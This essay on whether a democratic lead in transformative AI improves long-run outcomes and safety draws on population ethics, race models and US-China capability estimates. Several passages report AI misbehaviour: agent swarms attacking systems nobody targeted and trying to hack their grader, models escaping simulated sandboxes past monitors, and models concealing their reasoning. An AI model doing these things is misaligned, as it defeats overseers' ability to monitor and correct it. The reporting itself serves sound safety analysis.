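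Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask which moral theories are "easygoing", meaning that a wide range of futures come close to the best, and which are "fussy". Theories on which value grows in proportion to resources are very fussy. On these theories, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

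Whether a ceiling on value makes a nearly ideal future easy to reach depends on what the ceiling covers and how the theory combines good and bad. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small in comparison that its value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If it applies only to humanity's contribution, with separate limits for good and bad, a vast civilisation can reach the limit on good things and still lose most of its value to a tiny proportion of bad ones, because they still add up to a large amount. A theory that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling does make a nearly ideal future easy to reach, but it has an odd implication. If a million galaxies of good things exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bad ones, adding a utopia around one star would turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

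Fussy theories can also have the strange implication that it is worth risking a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a tiny chance of something better. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge this but still think fussy theories are more plausible. Someone who finds that gamble absurd could reasonably give easygoing theories more weight than they do, and would then estimate *F* to be higher.

Uncertainty between moral theories makes the problem harder. Suppose three theories are equally likely, and common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two of them and 0.0001 on the third. A simple average gives 0.53. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three theories, and nothing in the theories themselves supports that assumption.

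Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the choice of a common scale for moral theories matters, using a decision similar to that between a safe winner and an open contest. The safe option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. On one scale, the safe option is much better and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. On a second, they are nearly equal, and on a third, the ambitious option is much better. People could therefore agree on all the probabilities, including how likely each moral theory is, and still disagree about which option to choose.

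### Convergence and bargaining

Even if few possible futures are very good, people could still reach one by aiming for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for the arrangements that do. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether future people would similarly aim for the best futures.

They might do so if most people, given time and good advice, came to see what is valuable and wanted to bring it about. If this tendency were strong enough, even a global dictator would probably work out what was good and pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay believed this. Anyone who believes it has little reason to care whether a democracy wins, unless that makes survival more likely.

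MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that convergence would go that far. People now agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values pleasure and someone who values achievement will want very different things. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now may move far apart as people reflect more.

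Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes of fact and reasoning, but people may not want advice that challenges their basic values. Politicians, for example, usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that nobody wants to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

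Extreme wealth could help, because people run out of selfish uses for money. But today's billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return, by the essay's rough estimate. Some selfish desires are also hard to satisfy, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also use the same resources to meet different goals. If one values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

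Bargaining works less well between groups that each want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. Bargaining also lets people make threats. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless those who do care give up resources. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and good and bad counted equally, the future would lose at most about 2% of its potential value. If the worst suffering counts a hundred times as much as the best happiness, the same 1% would make the whole future worse than nothing.

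These considerations led MacAskill to raise his estimate of *F*. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1%. He revised it to about 10% after hearing some of the arguments, then settled on 5–10% after studying them further. This is one philosopher's judgment, and it could easily change again, since it rose tenfold in three years.

Bargaining also requires the people with the right values to have some power. If 1% of people hold those values, a randomly chosen committee of ten would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, while an assembly of 500 would almost certainly include at least one. Real committees are not random samples, and a lone member might achieve nothing, but the example shows why MacAskill and Moorhouse count concentrated power as an obstacle to good futures. They also count majority rule as an obstacle when it lets most people ban something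 they care little about but a minority values highly.

Someone who gives up on convergence might conclude that they should try to win power for their own values. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this is a poor plan for most people. If nobody converges, a person with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold still controls almost nothing. That person could do more good in a world where people do converge, by making humanity slightly more likely to survive, so it makes sense to act as if people will converge. But they concede in a footnote that this reply fails for anyone who is already extremely powerful. That includes the government of a leading country, which would be harder to dissuade from seizing control for its own values.

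### Viatopia and the long reflection

If we don't know which futures are best, it may be a mistake to aim at any particular one. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, proposes aiming for an intermediate state instead, much as people lost in the wilderness climb to higher ground to look around when they don't know where they should end up. This state, a *viatopia*, is a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

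One proposal for such a state is the *long reflection*, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then reflect on and debate what a flourishing society would be before doing anything irreversible. The reflection might not have to take long, because superintelligent AI could do a great deal of thinking quickly.

MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade. It should also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. A footnote in the EA Forum version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) sets a threshold: a viatopia's expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future.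 If the best feasible future is worth 1, a democratic outcome with a 90% chance of survival and surviving futures worth 0.10 has an expected value of 0.09, far below the 0.5 a viatopia requires.

In the comments on that post, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The image of higher ground is a partial answer, since we can see that avoiding extinction and keeping options open would help with almost any goal. It is much less clear how to arrange debates so that better arguments win, and Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thought a solution might require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. Mathers also noted that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power, although a few months earlier MacAskill had listed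 reducing it among the most promising ways to improve the future.

An intermediate goal also has a diplomatic advantage. Karnofsky wants a vision of how to use transformative AI that is "cooperation-compatible", meaning that people can promote it publicly and rivals who expect one another to follow it are likely to cooperate. His example of a plan that fails this test is setting up a global government by force while trusting only one's own judgment. If its rivals believed it, a government that promised to leave the large questions open would be asking them to concede less than one that promised to impose its own idea of utopia.

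### Objections to this way of thinking

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against giving flourishing so much attention is that it is hard to make progress on. A complete solution would gain the 72 points in the example, but nobody knows how to achieve even a small part of that gain. Most people already want to avoid dying, so warning them about a risk can prompt a lot of effort, but far fewer care how future generations use distant galaxies. A single company or country can fund alignment research or stockpile protective equipment, whereas rules about space or the rights of digital minds usually need international agreement. Some of these problems will also arise only after AI has transformed the world, and today's preparations may be irrelevant by then.

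MacAskill and Trammell reply that preventing AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, but years of research and new organisations made it possible to work on. People can also start with small versions of later problems. For example, rules for mining asteroids might set precedents for dividing up much larger resources. Their rough guesses are that flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. They conclude only that the two deserve comparable priority.

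Tractability matters for the policy claim but not for the conditional claim. If the futures in which humanity survives would be half as good under a democratic government's lead as after a race, that is a serious drawback even if nobody knows how to prevent it.

It is also uncertain whether what we do now will have a lasting effect on the quality of the future. An essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025) argues that several events that could plausibly happen soon would have persistent and predictable effects. Institutions may be one way to produce lasting effects. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) note that working institutions tend to reproduce themselves, as the US Constitution has done. They find it easier to defend effects over thousands of years than over millions. If the annual risk of extinction stays high, humanity probably won't survive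 long enough for the longer effects to matter.

People also object to the scale itself. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse granted that scoring futures as fractions of the best feasible one fails to convey an appropriate mood. A future worth 0.00001 sounds barren, but the number only compares it with the best feasible future. It could still be wildly better than the present, and its joy and discovery would be real. Another participant asked why we should aim for a tiny target we will probably miss when we could keep improving society from where it is. The two approaches mostly don't conflict, since a viatopia is largely a society that has become good at improving. If they did, this would be a good reason to prefer reliable improvement.

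Some moral views can't be placed on the scale, because they hold that certain outcomes are not comparable or because they reject the idea of impersonal value. Someone with such a view can't use the calculation to decide whether a democratic outcome is better than a race.

### Whether survival is better than extinction

MacAskill and Trammell assume that *F* is positive, meaning that surviving futures are good on average. If they were bad, raising the chance of survival would make things worse, because *S* is multiplied by *F*.

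In *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive* (2018), Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz defended the usual assumption that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation. They argued that future people are more likely to want to help others than to harm them, and could decide not to expand into space if they learned that it would do more harm than good. They added that much of the work to prevent extinction also prevents smaller catastrophes that could leave survivors with a worse future. Anthony DiGiovanni (2021) replied that the case is much weaker for anyone who gives extra weight to preventing suffering. Jacy Reese Anthis, in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), doubted that the expected value of humanity's survival is highly positive, partly because of how people treat animals and might treat digital minds.

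The option to stop later helps only if those in charge care about the harm, and in the worst futures they probably wouldn't. This makes it more important who builds transformative AI first. Someone unsure whether the future will be good has a reason to prefer a winner who would notice if it was going badly and be willing to stop.

*Suffering-focused* views hold that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and on the strongest versions no amount of happiness can compensate for extreme suffering. Suppose that, on such a view, the democratic outcome is worth −0.05 and race futures in which people survive are worth −0.06 on average. With a 30% chance of extinction, the race has an expected value of −0.042. The race is therefore better on this view, even though the futures people survive to see are worse, because survival is less likely. People with less extreme views may care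 most about the chance of a dystopia. They might favour one democratic winner because it would leave fewer rivals to carry out threats, or oppose it because nobody could resist if it became cruel.

It isn't obvious that people would cause less suffering than misaligned AI. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Research Questions* asks which kinds of computation only human-controlled AI would run and which only uncontrolled AI would run, because some might involve suffering. If a human civilisation would create more minds that can suffer than misaligned AI would, alignment is no longer a clear reason to prefer that a democratic government build AI first.

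*Person-affecting* views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On a strict version, extinction is terrible for the about eight billion people who would die, but it is no loss to the people who would never exist as a result. This reverses the verdict on the earlier example, in which a project raised the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowered the value of surviving futures. If failing to survive means that everyone dies, the project saves 800 million lives in expectation. A strict person-affecting view would weigh against that only the project's harms to people alive now, and perhaps to others who will exist whatever happens.

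Other theories of population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, also differ on extinction. On the *total view*, a population's value is the sum of its members' wellbeing, so a very large population of mildly happy people can be better than a small one of very happy people. On *critical-level views*, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive level. A future with a huge number of short but happy lives might then be worse than extinction. Someone with a critical-level view should worry more about the large, mediocre worlds on Karnofsky's list than someone with the total view. They should also be less impressed by a democratic government that promises only to keep humanity alive and growing.

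How much value extinction would destroy depends partly on what would follow it. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that other animals would eventually develop a civilisation if humans alone died out, and they put about even odds on aliens settling our part of the universe if life from Earth never did. A pandemic that killed only humans might therefore destroy less value than people assume. A misaligned AI could do more damage, because it might spread through space and take resources that aliens would have used well. In that case, an AI takeover would have negative value, which counts against whichever of the two scenarios is more likely to end in a loss of control over AI.

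### What democracy adds

Many people value democracy for its own sake. They think that people should have an equal say in decisions that bind them all, even if another system would make better decisions. How much this equal say adds to the value of a long-run future depends on how long the democracy lasts. If a government has free elections for twenty years after it builds transformative AI and then becomes a permanent oligarchy, those twenty years are a tiny part of the long-run future.

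How a future comes about could also affect the value of the whole future. MacAskill defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so that his framework can include the view that no future is near-best if a dictator seized power to create it, however benevolent the dictator. On that view, such a future would be worth less than 0.9, the threshold for near-best on his scale. This would rule out some apparent utopias, but it wouldn't affect the comparison between two futures worth around 0.1 unless a bad process also reduced the value of mediocre futures.

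Valuing democracy for itself also raises the question of who gets a say. Foreigners, people not yet born and animals have no vote in a national election, but a government with transformative AI might make permanent decisions for all of them.

Other people value democracy for what it does, such as allowing open debate, letting different ways of life coexist and removing leaders who make mistakes. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that, because we can't predict very far ahead, we may do more good by making institutions "better at getting better", for example through experiments they can learn from, than by designing ideal ones. This fits the idea that a good future depends on getting several separate things right. Suppose there are five, and a government has a 50% chance of getting each one right at first. If it can never revise its decisions, its chance of getting all five right is about 3%. If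 it has a 50% chance of later correcting each mistake, its chance rises to about 24%.

Democracies correct some kinds of mistakes better than others. Slaves, women and other oppressed groups won rights partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. But if digital minds could vote and anyone could create as many as they liked, whoever created the most could win every election, as Karnofsky notes. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people may vote to show loyalty to a group, and that a procedure for giving people what they want can lead to very different results from one for finding out what they think is right.

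An elected government can lack the features that make democracy useful. If its first leaders write permanent principles into its AI, later voters can't correct those principles. An outcome without a democratic winner might still have some of these features. For example, several powers that shared the future after a race might preserve more moral variety than a single elected government would, but they would also have more opportunities to threaten one another.

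## Whether a lead would make AI safer

Many people who want a democracy to lead in AI think its lead would also make AI takeover less likely, because a developer with no rival close behind can take the time to be careful.

### How a lead could buy safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to take over AI research and to go from roughly human level to vastly smarter than humans within months. During those months, developers may need to stop for half a year to check that they can trust their systems, or move much of their computing power from building stronger AI to alignment research. A country two years ahead could do this, which he calls "cashing in" part of its lead, and still be ahead afterwards. A country two months ahead would have no margin,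 and he thinks it would almost certainly race on.

For a lead to make AI safer, the leader must actually be ahead and know roughly by how much. It must choose to slow down, and the time it gains must be enough to make its AI safe. That AI must then protect people from AI that others later build less carefully. The plan can easily fail even if each of these four conditions looks likely to be met. If each had a 70% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the whole plan would have about a 24% chance of success. The real chances are unknown, and partial success would also be worth something.

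The need to protect people after the lead ends gets the least attention. If a lead lasts seven months, a misaligned AI that a rival builds in the eighth could still be a disaster. Aschenbrenner answers that the United States would use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear non-proliferation. He thinks it would have the power to do so because a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological lead of 20 to 30 years that the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War. That lead let the coalition destroy one of the world's largest armies in 100 hours of ground fighting, with 292 dead on its own side. The safety argument therefore depends partly on one country being able to dominate the others, which brings in all the dangers of that much power.

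Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first argued for a democratic lead mainly on grounds of power. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good AI could do, but it also proposes that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. Backed by its military superiority, the coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

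By September 2026, Amodei had come to care more about having time for alignment work. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used that time for alignment.

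Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. In his view, studying them would have taught researchers very little about today's risks. If he is right, a month of caution is worth much more around the time models become dangerous than well before it, and a leader should save its lead until then.

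Trying to extend a lead can also reduce the time available to prepare for dangerous systems. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company speeds up the whole field, although it also has more influence over how carefully others behave. If a country's effort to lengthen its lead by three months makes dangerous systems arrive six months sooner, the country loses three months of preparation overall, even if it spends the whole lead on safety.

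### Whether the leader would slow down

A government with a lead would still have to choose to slow down. That would be hard if it believed that being a few months ahead decides who dominates the world, because each month spent on caution would give up part of that lead.

Suppose another month of testing would lower the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points but raise the chance that the rival finishes first by 3 points. If the leader thinks the rival's success would be half as good as its own, the extra month gains it roughly 2 points of value and loses it 1.5, so it should wait. If it thinks the rival's success would be only a tenth as good, the loss rises to 2.7 points, so it should press on even though the technical facts are the same.

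Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and wants their lead to be as large as possible. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and thinks fear of China makes almost any lead feel too small. For example, people worry that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although its AI developers are mainly short of advanced chips and memory. If Qian is right, a longer lead may never make the leader more cautious.

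American politicians have given her some reason to think so. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposed slowing down after Amodei's essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had put the American lead at six to nine months. He concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Aschenbrenner would use a lead of that size to make time for safety work, but Sacks thought it was a reason to hurry.

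Some safety measures would slow AI development very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter, since America has about ten times as much computing power as China, which the post equates to a lead of one to two years. This may well be true of rules that require companies to test models and report the results, but such rules don't need much of a lead. The lead matters for measures that would cause long delays, such as stopping development for six months.

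Companies sometimes give up an advantage. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly sacrificed revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. This is the company's own account, and losing customers to another American company is very different from a government risking China's victory. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends extending the American lead to gain time and leverage for managing the risks of automated AI research. Unless such a policy also commits the country to slow down, it relies on future leaders to use that time and leverage to manage the risks.

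### Races in theory

In their 2013 report *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this choice. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

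A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* is the team's *enmity*, or how bad it thinks a rival's win would be. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

The case of two teams that know each other's capabilities is easy to solve. Let the leader be ahead by Δ. If it chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore overtakes if

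*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*

If Δ/*e* is at least 1, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Otherwise, it loses if its safety level is above Δ/*e*. The table shows the lowest risk of disaster the leader can achieve and still win.

| Enmity | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 75% | 50% |
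| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The percentages are high because the model assumes that a team with no safety measures is certain to cause a disaster, so they don't indicate the actual risk. The model is more useful for showing how safety changes with the size of the lead and the level of enmity. Doubling the lead doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain, up to the maximum, and doubling enmity halves it.

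Enmity measures how much less someone values a rival's safe win than their own. Someone who thinks the rival's win would be worth a tenth as much has an enmity of 0.9. People who convince others that a rival's victory would be terrible can therefore raise enmity and make the race more dangerous, even if they are right.

In this solution, the leader's safety depends on the *follower's* enmity, because the follower decides whether to overtake. A democracy that is ahead can be more careful if its rival doesn't greatly fear a democratic victory. Suppose the democracy increases its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 in a way that raises the rival's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The level of safety it can maintain then falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to about 63%, even though its lead has grown. If the democracy is behind, its own enmity limits how careful the other side can be.

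Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. If two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and both teams know them, the average risk of disaster at an enmity of *e* is *e* − *e*²/3, which is 42% for an enmity of 0.5 and 67% for an enmity of 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, not even its own, the risks fall to 0% and 50%. A team that knows it is only just ahead can't be very cautious without losing its lead, whereas a team that knows nothing can hope it has some room for caution. Publishing precise measurements of the gap between countries could therefore do some harm, although governments would need them to judge how much time they could spend on safety.

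Developers hurry because companies compete for profit, as well as because of enmity between countries. A company with a lead over China might therefore still hurry if it has no lead over its domestic competitors.

In the Armstrong model, a longer lead always helps, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, a follower might cause one too. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe on races between states to develop risky technologies, examines when a lead helps and when it hurts. As an invented example of how a lead could hurt, suppose a longer lead cuts the leader's own risk of disaster from 20% to 10%, but the follower decides it can't win by being careful and stops testing, so its risk rises from 5% to 20%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 24% to 28%. A lead is more likely to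 help when the follower gives up or feels safe in second place than when it takes more risks to catch up.

### How far ahead the United States is

On an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests of AI capabilities, Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a gap that ranged from 4 to 14 months. Later measurements are mostly similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) compared scores of 65 for the American Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and reported that American restrictions might widen the gap to nine months.

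For hacking, which matters to both safety and war, most of the evidence is about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many of the best are Chinese. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a UK AI Security Institute estimate that recent open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best of them, China's GLM-5.3, at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that China's Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the newest frontier models in a joint test by the two institutes.

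One measurement seems to show a smaller lead. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. It compared DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on a test called LiveBench with Anthropic's 83.4. But a model with a slightly lower score can still be many months behind. If the best score rises by 3% in six months, a model 3% behind is six months behind. Small gaps are also common on tests that the best models have nearly mastered, so the measurements in months are probably better for judging how long a leader could wait.

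All of these compare released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. That would make the lead about nine months, perhaps somewhat more.

The lead in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and should reach 141,000 by early 2028. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is about 7% of the capacity of the largest centre in the United States, and that Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap to close this decade. Comparing two data centres is weak evidence about whole countries,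 but the ratio is similar to an IFP estimate, cited by ChinaTalk, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs.

China can't easily catch up by making more chips. According to Epoch AI's analysis, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

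### Copying, theft and faster research

IFP calculates that sixteen times the computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, rather than seven. It also calculates that China recovers about half of those 13 months through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese companies gain a little more than this by following, because they can also buy older training data cheaply, learn from published research and steal secrets.

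This changes how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. Suppose it is seven months ahead and stops for six. If China continued at full speed, the gap would shrink to one month. But if half of China's progress came from following American models, and it had no new ones to follow, it would gain only about three months and still be four behind. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back finished models for longer might barely shrink it, because Chinese companies would also have to wait to copy them.

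The argument is strongest for delayed releases, which give developers time to test a model before the public gets it. But they don't by themselves stop a company from building a stronger model in the meantime, so they do less to prevent a takeover that begins inside the company. The argument for slowing development itself also depends on how much Chinese companies still copy American models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users has cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%, but it expects them to find ways around these defences. If the defences work, China falls further behind, but each month of American delay then shrinks the lead by more, because less of China's remaining progress depends on America.

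Theft is worse for the leader than copying. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal an AI that does AI research and use it to improve its own AI rapidly, with less caution than the United States. If the leader then paused for six months to check its AI, the thief would have six months to use the same system. A lead in models is therefore worth little for safety unless the leader can keep them secure, and strong security must come before any pause. But a thief with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could run far fewer copies of the stolen system, so the lead in chips would still give the leader some time.

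When research is faster, having a lead and losing it both matter more. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This estimate covers only one company. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written before METR's assessment, found good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but thought it less clear how much faster this would make AI's capabilities improve.

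If progress doubles in speed on both sides and China stays seven months behind, the capability gap grows to what used to be 14 months of progress. The leader gains a larger military advantage but still has only seven months to work on safety. If the capability gap stays the same instead, China reaches the leader's current level in three and a half months, which halves the time available for safety. Either way, a lead becomes more useful for dominating others than for being careful, unless AI speeds up alignment research as much as everything else.

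Copying also becomes more harmful if a copied model can speed up its new owner's research. The think tank CNAS (2026) makes this point about China, where the company MiniMax already says one of its models helped train itself. If only the United States has enough chips to automate its research, its lead could grow quickly without further help from policy. It would then have plenty of time, provided its leaders were willing to stop using automation to pull further ahead.

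### How much time alignment might need

Recent evidence gives little reason to think a few months would be enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

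In the good ending of *AI 2027*, the leading project uses its time to switch to AI systems whose reasoning people can read. The institute thinks other ways of overseeing AI cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. A leader might therefore have to spend part of its lead recovering a safety method it used to have without extra work, perhaps by returning to designs that are easier to monitor but less capable.

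Training good behaviour into a model is hard too. Jack Lindsey writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, a developer can spend months fixing every problem its tests reveal and still know little about how the AI will behave in untested situations, such as when it has a real chance to seize power.

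In late November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. Employees' fears don't measure the risk, but these employees have seen models that outsiders haven't. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but also that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. When leaders see the danger directly, they may be more willing to wait than the politicians' statements suggest.

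None of this shows that alignment needs years. Better tools might come within months, especially if AI does much of the research. But the extra year or two that Amodei wants is longer than most measurements of the lead. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of about that length, 12 to 24 months. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that such controls are difficult because China can respond by restricting rare earths, and its companies can rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

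How much a longer lead helps depends on how much extra time alignment needs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that three more months would be enough, a 30% chance that it would take a year, and a 50% chance that it would take five years. Then a leader that spent its whole lead on safety would have these chances of success:

| Lead | Chance that it is long enough |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 0% |
| 7 months | 20% |
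| 24 months | 50% |
| 36 months | 50% |

On these numbers, extending the lead from seven months to two years is very valuable, and a third year adds nothing. If alignment takes five years, no lead that anyone has measured or proposed is long enough, and the leader would also need its rivals to slow down.

In the earlier example, a race had a 30% risk of extinction and surviving futures were worth 0.1, giving an expected value of 0.07. These estimates assume that all of this risk comes from misalignment and is the same however long alignment takes. A leader with a seven-month lead and a 50% chance of spending it on safety would remove the risk in 10% of cases. The risk would fall to 27%, and the expected value would rise to 0.073. That gain would be cancelled if surviving futures were about 4% worse under the leader than after a race. With a two-year lead and the same 50% chance of spending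 it on safety, the risk would fall to 22.5% and the break-even loss would be about 10%. If the leader were certain to spend the two-year lead on safety, the risk would fall to 15% and the break-even loss would be about 18%.

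## How rivals would respond to a government bid to lead

A lead adds less safety if the effort to gain it makes rivals hurry. A government that starts a large project to build transformative AI shows that it thinks being first could be decisive, and other governments may react to that belief whether or not it is correct. A rival that fears domination could merge its companies' efforts into a national project and cut back on testing. It could also steal the leader's models, sabotage the leader's data centres, or attack before the leader's project succeeds.

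A lead held by private companies can cause some of the same fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research that found Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Export controls can cause this fear too. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which tighter American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. But a government-led project would leave no doubt that the government itself meant to use the technology.

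### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. For the sake of argument, they assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require AI to improve too suddenly for others to keep up, and to overcome nuclear deterrence. They also assume that states understand this advantage, act rationally and care most about their own survival. If either assumption were false, a state would have little reason to race.

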